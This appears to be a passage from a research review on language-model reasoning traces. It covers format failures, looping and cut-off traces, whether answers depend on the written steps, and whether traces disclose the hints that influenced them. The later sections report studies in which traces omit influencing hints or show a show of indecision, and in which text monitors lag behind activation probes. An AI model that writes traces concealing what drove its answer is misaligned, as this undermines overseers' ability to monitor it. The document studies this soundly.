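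For four of the seven models, leaving out the reasoning prompt worked better than any remedy. Review helped the larger models but made Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B worse, perhaps because they are poor at finding their own mistakes. The classifier was the most consistent remedy, though it needs separate training for each model. Li and colleagues trained it on half the prompts and tested it on the other half, so its column isn't strictly comparable with the rest. The R1 distillations normally write a reasoning trace without being asked, so their first column may still include reasoning.

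Software can also force the format by blocking any token that would make the output invalid. This guarantees valid JSON as long as the output is complete, but it can change the answer. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), merely asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points in three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

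### Instructions about the trace itself

Models follow instructions about their reasoning trace much less often than instructions about the main response. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 mathematics and science questions with instructions such as reasoning only in French, using no commas or staying under a word limit. The instruction applied to the trace in one run and to an explanation in the main response in the other. Averaged over six models, compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the main response. No model wrote its trace in JSON or in capitals when told to. The smallest model was the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation and the others had at least 20 billion parameters, so the averages mostly describe larger models.

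Models followed instructions about their traces less often on datasets where they got fewer questions right, even after the researchers controlled for trace length. When the researchers told a model that its trace had broken the instruction and let it try again, compliance rose by about 17 points on average. Training GPT-OSS-20B on traces edited to obey such instructions raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%.

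These failures don't break the format of the final answer, because a program normally deletes the trace before checking the answer. But a developer can't count on traces being in a form that software can read. The tone of a trace may be easier to control than its format. When Nyandwi and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to express constant doubt, nearly all of its traces expressed some doubt.

### Traces that run out of room

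If a model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, it gives no final answer. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens for the trace and answer together, the model got 56.9% of problems right with reasoning on and 93.1% with it off. At 256 tokens, the figures were 18.0% and 87.5%. Accuracy with reasoning on caught up only when the limit was about 2,048 tokens.

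They split the accuracy into two parts. If $F$ is the share of traces that finish within the limit,

$$\text{accuracy} = F \cdot a_{\text{finished}} + (1-F) \cdot a_{\text{cut off}}$$

With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the traces finished, and 99.0% of those ended in a right answer. The rest were 31.8% accurate, so the overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. Cut-off traces could still be scored as correct because the software searched them for an answer and took the last number if it found none. Models finish easy questions sooner, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that finishing makes a model accurate.

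Nie and colleagues also tried giving the answer its own token budget. If a trace was cut off, they passed it to the same model with reasoning turned off and asked for an answer. On MATH-500, a method built on this idea scored 74.0% with a 4,096-token limit on the trace, compared with 71.0% for ordinary reasoning with 4,096 tokens in total. The unfinished traces therefore contained useful work that normal grading would have discarded.

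A much larger token limit reduces the number of responses that are cut off but doesn't eliminate them. Althoubi found that with a limit of 32,768 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses to MATH-500 were cut off, compared with 6.8% to 11.4% of AIME responses from the four reasoning models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes a Qwen model's implausibly low early score of 27.2% to cut-off responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checking how often a model hits the limit before trusting any accuracy figure.

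### Traces that never end

Some traces would probably not finish under any reasonable token limit. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation twice on the same 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that finished | 56.5% | 62.0% |
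| Accuracy when finished | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 11.5% | 6.6% |

Difficulty explains only part of the gap. In the first run, the model finished 18 of the 59 problems from the last third of the exams, where the problems are usually hardest. It got all 18 right and none of the other 41. The pattern also held on the 2025 exam, which the model could not have seen in training. It finished 11 of those 30 problems, and got all 11 right and none of the other 19.

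The share of unfinished traces is probably higher than in normal use, because Oladri and colleagues used greedy decoding and a 10,000-token limit, which is low for AIME. In greedy decoding, the model always takes its most probable next token. DeepSeek advises against it because it encourages repetition. Greedy decoding also involves no random draws, so the two runs should have matched. Small rounding differences or a change in the setup are more likely causes of the difference than sampling variability, which is the paper's explanation.

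Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied how repetition depends on randomness in decoding. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness, R1's 1.5-billion-parameter distillation looped in 76% of its AIME responses and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. With greedy decoding, which has no randomness, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its larger teacher model, QwQ-32B, in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

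The gap between student and teacher suggests that imperfect imitation causes some loops. Suppose that at a certain kind of step the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible next steps is the right one, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time. In general, if the teacher restates with probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish $n$ ways forward, each way forward gets a probability of

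$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

and the student gets stuck when this is less than $p$.

In one trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a two-letter word is formed. When Pipis and colleagues gave the text before the loop to QwQ-32B, the larger model made progress. In another trace, the small model made a mistake, detected a contradiction and started again, but it didn't find the mistake and repeated it several times. Adding randomness removed most loops in these models, but the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

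In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 tasks, such as long division and logical paradoxes, to provoke loops. They distinguished loops that repeat digits from loops that repeat statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
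| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 17.9% | 0.0% |

Digit loops are about equally common with and without reasoning training, but statement loops occur almost entirely in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues. But among the Qwen-based R1 distillations, larger models do produce statement loops less often, and differences between model families hide this trend. The looping rates are also far higher than on ordinary tests such as AIME 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter distillation looped on only 2 of 30 problems.

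### Does doubt warn of a format failure?

Doubt seems to be a warning sign in traces that never finish. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping traces with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition began. Failed attempts at self-correction, such as "I cannot solve it, but maybe I can try", often preceded the repetition. At this stage, the sentences still differed in wording but kept returning to the same ideas. The tasks were designed to cause loops, and the researchers don't report how often a similar burst of doubt occurs without leading to one.

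The start of a reasoning trace probably gives little warning that it won't finish. Oladri and colleagues used entropy and repetition, but not hedge counts, in the first 50 to 300 tokens of AIME traces to predict which would finish, and the AUROC was at most 0.595. A probe on the model's activations reached only about 0.61.

There is no direct evidence on whether expressed doubt predicts that a finished answer will be in the wrong format, because none of the instruction-following studies compared expressions of doubt with compliance. One case in the audit by Pandey and colleagues shows that a model can make such an error without hedging. The closest systematic evidence comes from Senthil Kumar, who scored how relevant each trace was to its constraint and found that this barely predicted whether the answer would comply. A model can discuss a rule at length and then break it, so doubts about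 a calculation seem unlikely to predict formatting errors, such as stray commas, any better.

### When format failures count as wrong answers

Scoring every format failure as a wrong answer can create a link between doubt and error. In an invented example, a model writes 100 traces that express doubt and 100 that don't.

| | Doubtful traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, required form | 60 | 76 |
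| Wrong answer, required form | 15 | 19 |
| Unfinished or in the wrong form | 25 | 5 |

Among answers in the required format, both groups are right 80% of the time (60 of 75 in the doubtful group and 76 of 95 in the other), so the lift of doubt is zero and its AUROC as a predictor of error is 0.5. Counting the 30 format failures as wrong lowers accuracy to 60% in the doubtful group and 76% in the other. The lift falls to −16 points and the AUROC rises to 0.59, although doubt still doesn't help predict whether an answer in the required format is right.

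If traces without doubt were the ones that tended to leave out the box or the option letter, the distortion would reverse, and doubt would appear to predict right answers. Dropping the format failures also has a drawback, because many unfinished traces come from questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

The effect can be large in real data. In the second run by Oladri and colleagues, 83 of the 200 responses counted as wrong, and 71 of those were unfinished. Flagging every trace that hit the limit would predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.91, without using the text. A count of "wait" or "maybe" would probably score well too, because such counts grow with length. Only 12 finished traces ended in a wrong answer, too few to show whether doubt predicts mathematical mistakes.

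## Does the final answer depend on the written steps?

When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its final answer usually depends on them. In one test on such problems, Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters carried a false step through to the final answer more than 90% of the time. When a model can answer a question directly, changing the trace often makes little difference to its answer. The smallest models can appear to ignore their traces when they are only making further mistakes.

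### Four ways to change a trace

The answer depends on the trace if changing the written steps changes the answer. This dependence is one sense of "faithfulness", the usual term for whether a trace reflects how a model reached its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four tests, shown here on the problem in which the school gives away 15 of the 84 pens.

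| Test | Change to the trace | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut it off after "7 boxes of 12 pens" and ask for the answer | If the answer is still 69, the model didn't need the rest |
| Added mistake | Change 84 to 94 and let the model continue | If the answer becomes 79, it depends on the written step |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps | If accuracy falls, the exact wording mattered |
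| Filler | Replace the steps with a row of dots | If accuracy stays high, extra computing time was enough |

In the researchers' example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When a false step changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on an ordinary assistant model with 175 billion parameters, whose traces were mostly three to six sentences long. On algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, where the model was already 82% to 96% accurate without a trace, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Dots in place of a trace didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight question sets, and paraphrasing the trace rarely lowered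 accuracy.

A trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than answers on any other test did, except algebra.

### Larger models, and a bias towards certain letters

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or there were fewer numbers to add. This is probably because a more capable model can often reach the answer without the trace.

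Models below 13 billion parameters were a puzzle, because on most tests they also changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model, although they were less capable. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a likely explanation in other small models, which tend to choose the same option letter whatever the question. They corrected for this by shuffling the options and asking again without a trace:

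$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by the trace}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

A higher corrected score means the answer depends less on the trace. Suppose a weak model always chooses A. The trace never changes its answer, so on the simpler measure the answer appears not to depend on the trace at all. But shuffling the options never changes its letter either, so its corrected score is only 1. Suppose the trace leaves a strong model's answer unchanged on 90% of four-option questions. When the options are shuffled, the model still picks the right one, so its letter stays the same only about a quarter of the time. Dividing 90% by 25% gives a corrected score of 3.6.

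This correction removed much of the apparent unfaithfulness in the smallest models of the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones still depended less on their traces.

However, the corrected score rose with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$, compared with 0.025 before the correction). A model that is right both with and without a trace gives the same answer both times, so the measure makes accurate models look unfaithful. Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using changed answers to measure faithfulness.

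### One false state in a list of swaps

One way around this problem is to use a task that models can't do without writing the steps, and in which each step has exactly one right result. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) placed four letters in four numbered boxes and gave models a list of 2 to 24 swaps. After each swap, the model wrote down the contents of every box. Xin then replaced one of these lists of contents with a false one and let the model continue.

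The item below is invented but follows the same design. Each state lists the contents of boxes 1 to 4 in order.

| Step | True state | Trace with a false state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D C A B** (inserted) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

If the model works from the false written state, it answers A C B D. If it keeps track of the letters internally instead, it answers A C D B. Any other order means it made a separate mistake.

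Xin gave 1,800 of these problems to each of 25 models and counted a model as capable if its own steps were correct up to the edit at least half the time. With four or more swaps and no written steps, the capable models averaged 4.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. The table gives percentages for the versions of each model trained as assistants.

| Model | Own steps right up to the edit | Followed the false state | Followed it, when own steps were right |
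|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The base versions of Qwen3, before assistant training, gave similar results, from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion. At 4 billion parameters and above, assistant training changed the rate in the last column by less than 3 percentage points.

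To follow a false state, a model must both use it and carry out the remaining swaps correctly. A model might read D C A B, work from it, and get the next swap wrong. It would then count as not following the edit, even though its answer depended on what was written. This helps explain why the rate of following and the accuracy of the steps correlated at 0.99 across the 25 models.

Xin separated dependence from ability by looking only at problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the point of the edit. On these problems, Qwen3-0.6B followed the false state 44% of the time instead of 18%, which suggests that much of its low score came from lack of skill. Larger models still followed the false state more often, and Xin concludes that small models depend less on their steps even when those steps are right.

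That conclusion may go too far, because the control covers only the steps before the edit. To follow a false state to the end, a model must also get every later swap right. Across all the edited problems, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, returned to the true sequence in only 3% of cases, reached some other wrong arrangement in 55%, and gave no readable answer in 24%. In every model, the final answer contradicted the last written step in at most 2% of cases. Qwen3-0.6B mostly lost track of the boxes after the edit, so even 44% probably understates how much its answers depended on the trace.

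Xin switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, so these traces were short lines that followed the format of three worked examples, with no "wait" or rechecking. Answers may depend less on any single step in a long, self-questioning trace. In the editing experiment by von Recum and colleagues, reasoning models usually recovered from a wrong step.

The kind of error also matters. A wrong calculation usually conflicts with numbers in the question, so a capable model can redo it. Xin's false state is a possible arrangement, so the model could detect the error only by repeating all the swaps from the start.

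This also helps explain why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written steps. Large models could often answer the questions in that study directly, whereas no model Xin tested could do four swaps without writing them down. With only two swaps, Qwen3's accuracy without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. Xin expects models to depend less on short traces as they get better at solving such problems internally.

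### A false number at the end of a trace

Smaller models seem to depend more on their traces when the change comes at the end. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 distillations and Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched on, on grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They either removed a third of the trace or changed a number in its last sentence. The table shows the English results.

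| Model | Accuracy lost when the last third was removed | Accuracy lost after the false number | Gave the false number as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51% | 87% | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38% | 26% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70% | 84% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 23% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% | 18% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 25% | 2% |

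The losses are shares of each model's original accuracy. In the R1 distillations, smaller models lost more when the last third of the trace was missing, and they gave the false number more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely more on the end of the trace and larger ones more on earlier steps.

The trend is weaker outside English. Averaged over all 11 languages, the Qwen-based distillation with 1.5 billion parameters gave the false number least often, 45% of the time, compared with 59%, 51% and 49% for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

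The two Qwen3 models rarely gave the false number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problems were in these models' training data. But a model that had memorized the answers should also have stayed accurate without the last third of its trace, and removing that third eliminated most of Qwen3's accuracy. Another possibility is that the result appears more than once near the end of Qwen3's traces, so changing one number leaves the right one nearby.

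These results seem to conflict with Xin's, but the two tests require different things of a model. In Zhao and colleagues' test, even a weak model can copy the false number, while a strong model can more easily resist it by using earlier steps or solving the problem again. In Xin's task, a model has to calculate correctly from the false state to follow it, and has almost no way to tell that it is false. Greater ability therefore makes a model less likely to follow the edit in Zhao and colleagues' test but more likely to follow it in Xin's.

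### Giving a model part of its own trace

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a normal trace contributes to the answer, which tests that add errors don't show. The researchers had each model write a full trace for a multiple-choice question. They then gave it the first 10%, 20% and so on of that trace, ended the reasoning there, and recorded the probability of each option letter as the next token.

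Accuracy generally rose as the models received more of the trace, most steeply over the last 40%. A longer trace also gives a model more text to process and a more careful style to continue, and either might have helped. The researchers therefore replaced the trace with other text of the same length: random tokens, the trace from another question, or the model's own trace with its tokens shuffled. The table shows accuracy without a trace and the change in percentage points with each kind of text.

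| Model and test | No trace | Own trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Own trace, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 30.8% | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 30.8% | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 38.4% | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
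| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the trace's content about the question. Random tokens had almost no effect, so length alone isn't enough. A trace from another question has the right style, including the usual hesitations, but it didn't help on GPQA and lowered performance on MMLU-Pro. The shuffled trace helped somewhat, perhaps because it still contained key terms and the letter of the chosen option.

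The Qwen3-8B figures understate the value of its traces. In about 27% of cases, the model started to put its answer in a box instead of giving a single letter. The researchers compared only the letters' probabilities, which strongly favoured A in those cases. On MMLU-Pro, the model's accuracy was 33.6% in the boxed cases and 71.6% in the rest.

A trace can also lead a model away from the right answer. The five models tested, including two larger ones from OpenAI, answered 7% to 11% of GPQA questions correctly without a trace but incorrectly with the full one. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was 4% to 5%.

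The researchers also gave Qwen3-14B partial traces that had led Qwen3-4B to wrong answers on GPQA. When Qwen3-14B had to answer immediately, it gave the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 26% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, it gave the same wrong answer 36% of the time and the right one 44% of the time. Some of the shared errors would probably have occurred anyway, since the two models may find the same questions hard. But the improvement shows that a model can partly recover from a misleading trace if it can continue reasoning.

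Ballon and colleagues say their experiment doesn't test whether traces are faithful to a model's internal computation. A full trace often states the answer near the end, so part of the late gain may come from the model copying it. The model could also have settled on that answer before the trace stated it.

### Which parts of the trace the answer draws on

A model's attention to the tokens of its trace gives some idea of which steps the answer draws on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied it in two R1 distillations with 7 and 8 billion parameters and in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These models write a short worked solution after the trace. For each token $i$ of that solution, the researchers computed the average position of its attention in the trace,

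$$y_i = \sum_j t_j\, a_{ij}$$

where $t_j$ is the position of trace token $j$, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of the attention to the trace that goes to that token. If half of this attention goes to a step at 0.2 and half to one at 0.6, the average position is 0.4.

In correct solutions, this position usually moved steadily forward as the model wrote its answer, and attention kept returning to a few important steps. In wrong solutions, attention was usually scattered. Three people checked 200 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model for the pattern seen in correct solutions.

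| | Orderly attention | No orderly attention |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 159 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 23 |

The annotators disagreed about the remaining three. The pattern is closely linked to right answers, but attention alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace, because a model can attend to a token that has no effect on its answer. A clear, correct trace may also produce both orderly attention and a right answer.

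Chen and colleagues also changed the model's activations to encourage the orderly pattern. When they did this only while the model wrote its answer, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.6%, a gain of about ten problems that could be due to chance. When they also did it during the trace, accuracy rose to 88.1%, and the average number of uses of "wait" per problem fell from 9.4 to 7.6. That larger gain can't be attributed to how the answer uses the trace, because the trace had changed.

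In one of their examples, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the trace. A boy with 20 red and 15 blue cubes gives two fifths of the red and one third of the blue to a friend, who "had" 10 red and 12 blue. The question asks how many cubes the friend has now. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote a long trace full of "wait", switching between two readings. The total is 35 if the friend had the 10 and 12 cubes before the gift, and 22 if the friend had them afterwards.

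The model ended its trace by choosing 35, the correct answer, and rejecting 22. In its solution, it then went back to the reading it had just rejected and got the problem wrong. Counting uses of "wait" would have flagged this answer, but someone who read only the trace's conclusion would have expected a correct answer. The researchers describe such cases as rare. In most of the wrong answers they examined, attention was scattered, but the trace had not first reached the right result.

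### Testing dependence when the answer is wrong

Tests that use a model's behaviour to judge whether its trace is faithful work less well when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several such tests with human judgements. The tests separated faithful from unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67 when the answer was right, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong.

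About 69% of the traces that people labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore identified unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.696, at least as well as any of the measures. A language model asked to judge the traces did better, with an AUROC of 0.830 for traces with right answers and 0.679 for those with wrong ones.

The human labels are an imperfect standard because people who read a trace can't see the computation behind it. They may label a trace unfaithful because its reasoning is bad, even if the model used every step. The low scores could therefore mean either that the measures fail on wrong answers or that the readers mistook bad reasoning for unfaithful reasoning.

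## Does the trace disclose what the model believes and what influenced it?

Traces often leave out a hint that changed the model's answer, and model size explains little of how often this happens. On easy questions, a large model can also keep weighing options in its trace long after its activations indicate its final answer. Small models' activations rarely indicate the answer so early, so the indecision in their traces may reflect their internal state more accurately, though nobody has tested this directly.

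### How disclosure differs from dependence

Disclosure and dependence are different senses of faithfulness. A trace discloses the model's belief if it reports the answer the model currently favours, and an influence if it mentions what pushed the model towards that answer. "Belief" here means only the answer that researchers can read from the activations or get by making the model answer immediately.

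Suppose a model correctly answers "Rome" when asked whether Rome or New York is further north. The prompt then adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is New York. The model writes that New York has colder winters and that colder cities lie further north, so the answer is New York. Editing the trace to give the two latitudes changes the answer back to Rome, so the answer depends on the written steps. But the trace never mentions the professor, so a reader would attribute the mistake to bad geography.

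### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding out a model's answer partway through its trace. A probe used the activations to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, rather than whether its answer would be correct. Forced answering cut the trace short and took the model's most probable answer letter. A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and gave the option the model seemed likely to choose, or "N/A" if the text showed no leaning.

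If the probe can predict the model's answer well before the monitor can, the trace does not yet reveal that answer. The researchers call reasoning of this kind "performative". They found a lot of it in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and in GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts. There, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, closely in R1 and less closely in GPT-OSS.

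One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe estimated R1's confidence in option B at above 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Much of this text seems unnecessary. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

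They repeated the MMLU test on four of R1's distillations. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each model, averaged over all positions in the trace.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Change over the trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | 55.4% | Near chance at first, with a sharp rise in the second half |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 64.5% | Flat, then a late rise |
| R1 distillation, 14B | 71.8% | Flat, then a late rise |
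| R1 distillation, 32B | 73.4% | Flat, then a late rise |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% | High early, then level |

The gap between probe and monitor was narrower in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that small models need the trace to work out an answer that R1 can recall at once. R1's gap started wider but closed faster.

A small model's trace may still leave something out, despite the smaller gap. Even in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe outperformed the monitor throughout. However, the researchers had told the monitor to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which would delay its predictions for any model. An inaccurate probe is weak evidence that a model has no favoured answer, because the probe may have missed it. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, probes on most layers failed, possibly because their training was unstable.

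### Real indecision or display?

These results suggest that the same words could mean different things in different models. "Maybe it's B" may be an accurate report of uncertainty in a small model whose activations don't yet favour any option, but a misleading one in a large model whose activations already clearly favour one.

The data support this reading only indirectly, because Boppana and colleagues examined passages of doubt only in the two large models. They called a trace highly confident if the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. The monitor then marked every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization.

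| Model (MMLU) | Such steps per 100, highly confident traces | Such steps per 100, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Changes of course were about half as common in highly confident traces, so even in large models, at least some of them are not just for show. The paper goes further and treats those that occur as genuine, but that doesn't follow for the ones in highly confident traces, where the probe found no indecision. Problem difficulty may also explain part of the difference in frequency.

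A stricter test is whether doubt appears when the model's favoured answer changes. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 points in the probe's confidence and checked whether the model reconsidered within the next ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump as at other times. It didn't on GPQA, where GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a jump. The results also changed substantially with the size of the jump and the number of steps.

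Nobody has run either test on a small model. The 1.5-billion-parameter distillation learned to write "wait" from R1's traces, so it might write the word in the same kinds of places whether or not its own activations show uncertainty. If so, its written doubt would often match its uncertainty only by coincidence.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace discloses an influence by adding one to the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but their traces didn't mention it.

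Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. The disclosure rate is

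$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the trace attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Young measured it in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, software accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The table shows nine of the twelve models.

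| Model | Parameters (active at a time) | Claude's judgement | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano 9B | 9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 21B (3B) | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B (5B) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B) | 74.8% | 94.8% |
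| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B (37B) | 89.9% | 97.6% |

By Claude's judgement, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, whose size is undisclosed, to 89.9%. The number of active parameters explained little of the variation ($R^2 = 0.07$). Two 32-billion-parameter models differed by almost 25 percentage points, and Young concludes that training matters more than size. But the study included only two models below 14 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about differences among small models.

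The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the classifier. Overall, it was 69.7% by Claude's judgement and 82.6% by the other method. For hints from a professor, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%, probably because a trace can mention the professor's opinion and then give the same answer as if it had been reached independently. The two Olmo models also change places in the ranking, although Young says the ranking is stable across the two methods. The larger Olmo model has the higher disclosure rate by Claude's judgement and the lower rate by the other method.

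The panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so it could miss a later mention of the hint. Olmo 3 7B's median trace was 3,818 tokens long, or very roughly 15,000 characters.

Disclosure, as judged by Claude, also depended on the kind of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a claim that the model had given that answer before, and highest, at 79.4%, when the hint came from a stolen answer key. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, which may help explain why R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in theirs. Some of the answer changes counted as undisclosed influence may also be due to chance. An unsure model can change its answer when any text is added to the prompt, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option.

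### Size before and after training for disclosure

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also found that size made little difference at first. They gave three Qwen3 models two-option questions with hints. A second language model read each trace and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. Its score combined the share of influenced answers it caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it wrongly flagged:

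$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times (1 - \text{share wrongly flagged})}$$

Qwen3-4B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 both scored 35%. With no false alarms, that would mean catching only about 12% of influenced answers.

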